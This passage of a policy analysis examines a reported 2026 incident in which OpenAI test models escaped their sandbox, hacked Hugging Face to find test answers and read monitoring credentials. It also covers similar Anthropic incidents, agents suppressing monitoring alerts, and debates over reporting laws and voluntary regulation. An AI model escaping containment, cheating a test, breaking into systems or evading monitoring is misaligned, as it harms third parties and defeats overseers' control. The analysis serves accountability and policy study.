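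For accountability, what a law requires matters more than whether Congress or a state passes it. A national law with an expert regulator could do more than three state attorneys general. But if Congress blocked the state laws without creating equivalent duties, developers could legally stop publishing frameworks and reporting incidents in the United States, and most of what they told the public would again be voluntary. Even a federal law that copied the current state rules could prevent states from improving them. In December, California legislators introduced bills that would add independent oversight of frontier developers and address AI systems that improve themselves. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft federal act could conflict with some of these bills.

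## The 2026 Hugging Face breach under voluntary disclosure and under law

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed a great deal about the Hugging Face breach, but officials in several American states and the European Union still investigated the company. The case allows an unusually direct comparison between voluntary disclosure and law.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards so that the test would measure their full ability. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including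 credentials for a security monitoring tool. No human directed the attack. An unreleased research model carried out most of it, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

### Who knew what, and when

The New York Times reported on 29 September, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, concerned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a passage of the article reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). The employees said that no new security measures followed.

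OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also said it needed to improve faster, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report. In that summary he does not deny that executives received the emails.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe two more warnings. In late May an internal team noticed that models under test had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

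| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before July | OpenAI executives | Two employees thought the monitoring of tests was inadequate | The employees |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Models under test had reached the internet | Its own observation |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Models were behaving suspiciously | A monitoring tool |
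| 16 July | The public | An AI agent had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI's security team | OpenAI's own models were responsible | Its investigation of an alert the day before |
| 21 July | Hugging Face and the public | The same | OpenAI |
| 28 July | The public | The models had also used accounts on four other services | OpenAI |
| 26 August | The public | OpenAI had missed the signs in May and June | OpenAI |
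| 17 September | The public | OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face as early as May | Press reports |
| 29 September | The public | Executives had brushed aside the employees' warnings | The New York Times |

Teams at OpenAI also shared information poorly. When the security team dealt with a related outage in early July, its leaders did not know what the other team had seen in May. They fixed the immediate problem, and the tests resumed.

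Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI worked out who was behind it. After that, OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long, so its disclosure is weaker evidence than it may seem that the company is willing to volunteer bad news. But the day before, OpenAI had also disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports.

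### What OpenAI volunteered

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) named the victim, accepted that its models were responsible, and said it had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test. It did not mention the warnings of May and June. OpenAI called these findings preliminary, and the statement's writers may not yet have known what their colleagues had seen. A week later, OpenAI also reported the accounts on the four other services and explained that the unreleased model was a research prototype.

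The first statement's headline described OpenAI and Hugging Face as partners addressing an incident, and its text invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". In the statement itself, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. A few days later, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he asked the company for "radical transparency", the release of the attack's details for others to study, and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Executives at other AI companies also demanded details. OpenAI promised them a report but had given no date as of 24 July (Fortune, 2026).

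The report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the first statement, and was much franker. OpenAI admitted that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their surroundings and that its best monitoring system had not covered these tests. The company calculated that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face if it had covered them. METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day.

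OpenAI was less consistent about its own fault. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying blog post says they "should have". OpenAI comes close to admitting a mistake in the blog post, but in the report it concedes only that a better outcome was possible.

Some facts came out only in September, when Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and looked for vulnerabilities in the site as early as May. The timeline in OpenAI's August post has no entry about Hugging Face before 10 July. OpenAI may have regarded the earlier activity as a separate matter, but someone relying on the timeline would have thought the agents first targeted Hugging Face two months later than they did.

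OpenAI also made changes that took time and money. It paused one kind of training on the latest models it intended to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and moved staff to security and safety work. It now requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might well have stopped the test on 27 June.

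However, OpenAI alone decided on these measures, and it can relax them without outside approval. It delayed its Astra model in August while it reviewed its safety practices, then released the model in September. The new safeguards may have been ready by then, but no outside body had to agree that they were.

### Why California required no report

Under SB 53, developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The statute recognises four kinds:

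1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies or is physically injured as a result.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

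In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that the state said the breach did not meet this threshold. The first three categories clearly do not fit, since the models injured nobody and the reported damage was far below the $1 billion that would count as a catastrophe. OpenAI did lose control of a frontier model, but the third category covers loss of control only if someone gets hurt.

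The fourth category is less clear. KQED explains that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed its test to elicit attacks on software, not deception of OpenAI, so a court could find that the exclusion does not apply. Officials would still have to show that the models deceived the company and that this revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's description of the breach as a "warning shot" about loss of control would help them with the second point.

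The vetoed bill SB 1047 had a lower threshold for reporting. It would have required developers to report an incident within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September he argued that Governor Newsom had made a mistake in choosing SB 53, the narrower bill.

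A different reporting threshold could have mattered a great deal. If developers had been required to report within 15 days any model that reached the internet from a test without permission, OpenAI's report on the late May incidents would have been due around 10 June, a month before the main attack. If SB 53 had covered only the breach, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed it publicly.

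### The incident report in Europe

OpenAI did file a serious incident report with the European Commission, but about a different incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with messages. The Commission confirmed the filing on 7 September. It did not say when the report arrived or which provision it came under, according to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

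Hennis doubts that the AI Act required this report. A serious incident under the act involves death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An abandoned wiki full of chatter doesn't easily fit any of these categories. OpenAI had reasons to file anyway. Under the Code of Practice, which it signed, reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the AI Office had just gained the power to impose fines, which makes not reporting riskier than reporting when a company is unsure whether it must.

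The Hugging Face breach was far more serious, but the European rules may apply to it less well. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that they may not cover the model that did most of the damage. The act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release this one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the breach, was a commercial product, so OpenAI could conceivably have to report on it but not on the unreleased model.

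The Code of Practice also covers near misses, which the act does not mention. If near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the company has to reassess its safety framework. This could apply to what OpenAI's team saw in May, but the code does not require companies to report near misses to the AI Office as incidents.

By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over models that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the same uncertainty about whether the act covers models that escape from tests.

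### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

American officials mostly turned to older and more general laws. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena. OpenAI published its technical report two days later. The company had promised the report in July, so the subpoena did not prompt it, but pressure from the states may have affected how much the company included.

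When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his formal investigation, he said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He already had some influence over OpenAI through the binding agreement behind its restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models and the risks they pose. The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

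In its lawsuit of 16 November, California argues that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state calls the breach "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state also seeks civil penalties.

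Bonta described the breach as one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control". Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cautions that this is his own count and that the Guardian, which reported it, did not say what the incidents were, so they could range from serious break-ins to a model posting a file where it should not have. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards since July.

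Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT predates the breach and does not concern it. It has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). One allegation by the Florida Attorney General's Office, that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company, resembles the later reporting on the breach.

Criminal law may be of little use. Hutchins noted that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not know that their models were attacking Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, the response would eventually have included an indictment or sanctions.

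By early December no authority in America or Europe had announced a penalty against OpenAI over the breach.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic first disclosed a similar incident on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. By 9 September it had disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

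Unlike OpenAI's models, Anthropic's did not have to defeat the controls around them. Anthropic still blamed the models as well as the misconfiguration. It judged that they had behaved badly by discounting evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. This was a fairly severe judgment for a company to publish about its own product two months before selling shares, but Anthropic reached it without anyone outside the company.

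In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had reported any escapes, KQED warned that other developers might have had such incidents without disclosing them. Meta and Google have since acknowledged that their models also broke into outside systems during tests. These admissions support OpenAI's complaint that the problem is common to the industry, but OpenAI may still have misled people about its own safeguards, as alleged.

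Publicity about one company's failure seems to have encouraged others to disclose theirs, or at least to look for them. But nobody outside the companies can tell whether any failures remain undisclosed.

### The six conditions

| Condition | Voluntary disclosure | Law |
|---|---|---|
| A forum | No single one; OpenAI addressed the public, its own safety committee and invited reviewers | State attorneys general, a Californian court and the European Commission |
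| A duty to report | No | Not under SB 53; uncertain in the EU; yes in answer to a subpoena |
| A standard | OpenAI's own rules, which it rewrote | General law on unfair competition and public nuisance, which courts have yet to apply to such a case |
| Power to question and verify | METR and Redwood Research, with OpenAI's consent | Yes, through subpoenas and in court |
| A judgement | OpenAI's verdict on itself, and the reviewers' findings | None yet |
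| A consequence | Criticism, and delays OpenAI imposed on itself | None yet; a court could order changes, penalties and the surrender of profits |

The legal route meets more of the conditions, but by early December it had not produced a judgement or a consequence. The voluntary route had already produced both, though OpenAI mostly controlled them.

### Did the law fail?

California wrote SB 53 with loss of control in mind, but the first large public case fell outside its reporting duty. In this case, the missing duty probably made little difference after the attack, because OpenAI told the public sooner than the law would have required it to tell the state. According to KQED, OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

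The gap mattered more before the attack, because officials get no warning when a company must report only after injury or enormous damage has happened. Having to write a report in June would have made somebody at OpenAI compare what different teams had seen, though it might not have prevented the breach, since SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test. The gap will also matter when the victim is less alert than Hugging Face or the developer is less willing to talk.

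Only officials had the legal power to demand what OpenAI had not volunteered, which counts in the law's favour. METR and Redwood Research could investigate because OpenAI invited them, and Delangue could only ask.

So far, however, there is little public evidence that these powers have uncovered important facts. OpenAI itself disclosed the missed signals, and a newspaper reported the executives' replies. According to Boone, part of California's complaint relies on OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that some agents used inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Bonta wrote that the true extent of the violations remained unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency". The subpoenas may have produced much that the states have not released, and a trial would make more of it public.

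The case for legal powers is stronger on consequences, because OpenAI could end its own pause whenever it chose but could not do that with a court order. The most likely basis for such an order is California's general ban on unfair business practices, which is decades older than SB 53. The breach therefore supports both views, since SB 53 did not cover it but the older law gave the state a way to act.

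The lawsuit could also discourage disclosure. Developers that see a state quote OpenAI's research against the company may publish less, which they are free to do where reporting is voluntary. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem by generally not penalizing pilots for unintentional mistakes they report within ten days. A reporting duty for AI near misses could similarly protect companies that report promptly, while still allowing penalties for concealment.

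## The arguments over whether voluntary engagement is enough

People who agree about what happened in the Hugging Face breach still draw different lessons from it because they disagree about how much governments should leave to the companies. Four arguments cover most of this disagreement. Their supporters rarely state them as formal premises, but doing so makes it easier to see which claims can be tested against evidence.

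### Voluntary engagement is enough

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress hold that voluntary engagement is enough. Basu reported that David Sacks treated the September accord as a job already done. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that President Trump, asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, answered, "Because they're outstanding people." A more careful version of the argument does not depend on the executives' character.

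1. *Companies know more about their models than any government does.*

AI developers do mostly know more about their systems than governments do, as the British government admitted in 2023. But what a company knows does not always reach the people who need it, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the breach showed. A defender of voluntary engagement can fairly reply that a regulator would have known even less. However, banks also know more about their loans than bank supervisors do, and the supervisors still inspect them. The companies' knowledge is a good reason to let them design tests, but a much weaker reason to let them decide alone whether they have passed.

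2. *Technology changes faster than statutes.*

BBB National Programs makes this point in almost the same words. Wildeford adds a warning that American environmental reviews, which were meant to protect nature, have delayed clean energy projects for years.

Whether this is a serious problem depends on how specific the law is. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident did not cover the Hugging Face breach, which happened in the law's first year. Broader laws can last longer. Wildeford recounts that regulators used a 1991 law on prerecorded calls to fine a political consultant $6 million for imitating President Biden's voice with AI in calls to voters. The best objection is that such laws usually apply only after somebody has done harm, which would be too late in a catastrophe. But a legislature can also set a general duty in advance and let an agency update the details.

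3. *A bad reputation costs a company so much that it will behave well without legal duties.*

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", Basu reported. Most of the argument that voluntary engagement is enough rests on this premise, and the evidence for it is weak. Investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares the day after prominent critics called the company unsafe.

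Competition makes it harder for the threat of reputational damage to keep developers careful. Wildeford describes developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by cutting corners even though all would be better off if nobody did. Suppose two developers each earn 3 units of profit if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it earns 4 and its rival earns nothing. Each developer therefore earns one more unit by being careless, whatever its rival does. If outsiders detect carelessness one time in four, reputational damage must cost a company more than 4 units to deter carelessness, which is more than the company could earn.

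Defenders of voluntary engagement can point to Anthropic's voluntary delay of its next model, which suggests that a developer can afford to be cautious. The delay is weaker evidence that reputation is enough, since Amodei presented it as a model for a law.

4. *So governments do not need to impose duties of their own.*

Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that the public can manage without accountability because the companies will behave well anyway. The argument therefore defends voluntary engagement as a substitute for accountability, not as a form of it. Someone who mainly wants safe models could reasonably accept that substitute.

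### Voluntary engagement is a stage on the way to law

Wildeford gave the fullest version of this argument in February 2025, while companies were publishing safety frameworks for the AI summit in Paris. The accord also allows for it, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Republican Senator Thom Tillis told Roll Call about a similar process in which lawmakers would bring the industry together and find out which self-imposed rules it could operate within, perhaps leading to some kind of certification.

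1. *Companies can try out safety practices before anyone knows which ones work.*

Legislators have learned from practices that companies first adopted voluntarily, including safety frameworks and pre-deployment testing. But companies mostly try practices they find acceptable. No developer has experimented with letting a government veto its releases, so legislators have no experience of that to learn from. Wildeford answers that lawmakers can add requirements beyond those the companies volunteered, as Illinois did with annual audits.

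2. *Practices that work become standard across the industry.*

Whether voluntary engagement is enough is also an empirical question, and the record is mixed. Signatories of the 2023 White House commitments met, on average, only about half of the indicators used to assess them. Most large developers now have a safety framework, but several have weakened or dropped their promises to pause. The practices that spread most easily seem to be those that require little of a company.

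A practice that spreads among developers can have legal force before any statute requires it, because judges often look at what similar companies do when they decide whether a company was negligent. Wildeford draws on the legal scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who argue that negligence law could already apply to a developer whose carelessness let its AI create a damaging computer worm. But if every developer abandons a practice, an injured person can no longer cite it as the industry norm, although a court may still find the whole industry careless.

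3. *Legislators write the standard practices into law.*

California, New York and Illinois have all done this, so the premise is well supported at state level. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that Obernolte and Trahan's House draft would also codify existing federal programmes.

The main objection is the time it takes for voluntary standards to become law. Wildeford's model is aviation, where airlines adopted standards through industry associations and federal rules later built on them. Wildeford acknowledges that this took decades. Congress also required federal licences for pilots and aircraft in 1926, before every practice had matured. Commercial flying was still young, and industry leaders wanted federal rules. For AI, SB 53 took effect about two and a half years after the first White House commitments. Six months later,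 models that the law was meant to cover were breaking into other companies.

Industries also usually learn from accidents. Wildeford gives the example of a dam at Austin, Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. An AI accident, however, might be too large for anyone to learn from. The best reply is that the Hugging Face breach did limited damage and still led California legislators to introduce new bills in December. If future warnings are equally mild and lawmakers respond quickly, learning from accidents could still work.

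4. *So lawmakers should let voluntary engagement run before they legislate.*

The premises do not establish how long voluntary engagement should last. The companies promised in 2023 to keep their commitments until regulation arrived, but this set no deadline for regulation. The accord mentions future laws but gives no date for them and no test for when they would be necessary. Wildeford does not think lawmakers can wait indefinitely, and expects them to need stronger measures soon.

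### Voluntary engagement stands in the way of law

Yew and Judge argued much of this in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, took a related position in September, when he told the Senate that standards should be mandatory and asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would really restrain themselves at the expense of their share price.

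1. *Lawmakers act on AI mainly when the public is alarmed.*

Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, senators were pushing for AI legislation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Another senator tried to pass a bill requiring off switches. The Senate passed neither bill, so alarm was not enough to produce legislation.

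2. *Voluntary steps calm the public and give lawmakers a reason to wait.*

The argument against relying on voluntary engagement depends mostly on the empirical claim that it makes legislation less likely. In theory, visible voluntary effort can do this by reassuring legislators. On 29 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson pushed back against calls for regulation. According to Roll Call, he described no legislation he wanted and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles", with its layers of internal and external review. Politicians who preferred to do nothing could now cite that statement.

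However, the timing weakens the case against the accord. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the stalled negotiations early that morning, before the companies signed. The administration had also opposed most AI regulation long before the accord. Critics of the accord can reply that everyone knew about the White House meeting in advance, but it is speculation to say that this influenced senators.

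Disclosing safety failures seems to have helped the case for a law, even if signing the accord hurt it. When Senator Andy Kim spoke in favour of mandatory standards on 29 September, he cited incidents that AI companies had recently disclosed.

3. *When a law does pass, it adopts the standards the companies have already set.*

SB 53 fits this premise because it requires large developers to follow frameworks they write themselves, though this does not prove that the industry captured the law. The EU's AI Act does not fit because it sets its own standard.

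4. *So voluntary engagement makes real accountability less likely.*

Nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the voluntary commitments. It passed no general AI safety law before 2023 either, and industry lobbying and the president's opposition could explain the lack of one since. The argument is more convincing as a warning about pledges made while a bill is under discussion than as an explanation of why America still has no such federal law.

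### Law can be hollow too

Both defenders of narrow AI laws and critics of weak ones worry that a law may achieve too little. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of advance approval but warns that the disclosures could become a formality. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the House draft does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

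1. *Legal thresholds miss the models and incidents that matter.*

The Hugging Face breach is the clearest evidence on incidents. For models, the problem is that developers keep finding ways to achieve the same capability with less computing power. Reason Foundation estimates that efficiency doubles roughly every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today, the American threshold, could be matched with about 3.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. In almost four and a half years, it could be matched with 10²⁵, the European threshold.

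Legislators can lower the numerical threshold, though Reason Foundation doubts that California's official advisers will always persuade them to. A threshold based on what a model can do would last longer, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether the law applied to it.

2. *Penalties are too small to change the companies' behaviour.*

This is true of the state AI laws but not of the EU's AI Act or California's older unfair competition law, both of which allow far larger penalties.

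3. *Officials lack the expertise to enforce the law.*

Reason Foundation notes that large developers must send California regular summaries of risks from internal use even when nothing has changed. If the state office that receives them cannot pick out the important ones, it could miss a real danger amid the paperwork. California's first public summaries of incident reports, due in January, will offer some early evidence of whether it can.

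Governments can hire experts, as Britain has for its AI Security Institute, though the institute has no legal powers over companies. A regulator with both expertise and legal powers is possible, and the EU's AI Office is trying to become one.

4. *So whether a duty is legal or voluntary settles little.*

This argument goes too far, because even weak laws have allowed officials to send subpoenas that OpenAI could not refuse. A legislature can also correct each of the defects above by changing a threshold, raising a fine or hiring staff. When a voluntary commitment is too weak, outsiders can only ask the company to improve it.

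The two camps disagree about what to do with laws that have little substance. Reason Foundation would keep the law narrow and see whether the reports prove useful, though it accepts that useless ones might push legislators towards heavier rules. Critics would strengthen the law now. Evidence for the premises cannot settle the dispute, because the two camps also disagree about how much harm a few more years of weak rules could do.

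### What company leaders have asked for

Several tech CEOs whose companies are supposed to regulate themselves have asked governments to do more. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that in September there was little willingness in Washington to act on the industry's increasingly urgent warnings. Share prices of AI-related companies fell worldwide after leaders of some of the largest developers called for slower progress, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

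Anthropic has made the most detailed requests, including a power to block dangerous releases and a mandatory waiting period before a new model is used to help build its successors. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53.

These requests count against the view that voluntary engagement is enough, because they show that some of the accord's signatories disagree with it. In the example of the two developers, a law that fined carelessness more than one unit, with certain detection, would let both be careful without losing business to the other. A company can therefore want such a law out of self-interest. It may also want rules that suit it better than its rivals.

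### Bills before Congress

Several pending proposals would turn parts of voluntary engagement into legal duties.

| Proposal | What it would do | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Warner's Senate bill | Create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and early access to models | Blocked on 29 September |
| John Kennedy's Senate bill | Require an emergency off switch for superintelligent models | Blocked on 16 September |
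| Draft discussed by Senate negotiators | Create a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws | Talks stalled by 29 September |
| Obernolte and Trahan's House draft | Codify existing programmes and override some state AI laws for three years | Not formally introduced |

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, under which a board in the Commerce Department would set technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to adopt safety plans and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. They would also have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, whereas the voluntary process created in June sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum.

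Such a board would supply much of what voluntary engagement lacks: a specific forum, a duty to report, a standard that companies could not change on their own, and the access needed to verify their answers. Whether companies faced real consequences would depend on the penalties and how willing the board was to impose them. The reporting duty might have mattered in the Hugging Face case. If the bill's definition of an incident covered the models that reached the internet in late May, OpenAI would have had to report them by late June, before the main attack.

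Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call, he said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing variety of state laws, and argued that Congress should not legislate hastily or behind closed doors.

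Cruz's worry about concentrated power deserves some weight, because in June the same department cut off access to Anthropic's models without publishing its reasons. But senators could address this by letting companies appeal the board's decisions in court, while keeping the board. A single objection was enough to stop the request, so its failure is little evidence of how many senators support the bill. Cruz said he was working on a separate bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Warner said two days later that he would keep pushing his own bill.

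Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had tried the same procedure two weeks earlier with his AI Emergency Button Act, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, reports that Paul, a fellow Republican, stopped it. Paul argued that Congress could kill innovation if it acted before it understood the technology, according to the agency's Turkish-language report, *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*.

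An off switch could help in an emergency, but it would do less for accountability than Warner's board. OpenAI's staff could already have stopped their test after the alert of 27 June, and chose not to. A law that required the switch would also need to establish when a company must use it and who could question a decision not to use it.

The draft that Senate negotiators discussed in September could have gone further than either bill. Companies would have had to show that they were taking reasonable precautions, and the commerce secretary could have demanded proof. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The federal government would have gained the power to stop a release, which no state has, but with state laws overridden, the public would have depended much more on how one official used that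 power.

The November elections may have improved the prospects for a law. By 4 December the Associated Press had run the headline *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono sees an appetite for strict regulation among members of the new Congress but notes that President Trump could veto it. Londono recommends light rules that the president might sign. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so supporters of stronger rules would need many Republican votes, a change of mind at the White House or a new president.

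### Britain's compact and a possible bill

The British government has chosen to seek an international agreement first. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

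A parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). A practical argument for this order is that most frontier developers are American and could respond to a strict British law by launching their models elsewhere first. An agreement that included the United States and China would make it harder for them to do so.

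But G20 agreements do not normally bind even the governments that make them. Unless countries wrote the compact into their own laws, it would be another set of voluntary commitments, this time by governments, and a developer that ignored it would face no new penalty. A British bill could have a more direct effect by giving the AI Security Institute a legal right to test models, so that it no longer needed the companies' agreement. The institute already has the technical staff, and Britain would not need the rest of the G20 to agree.
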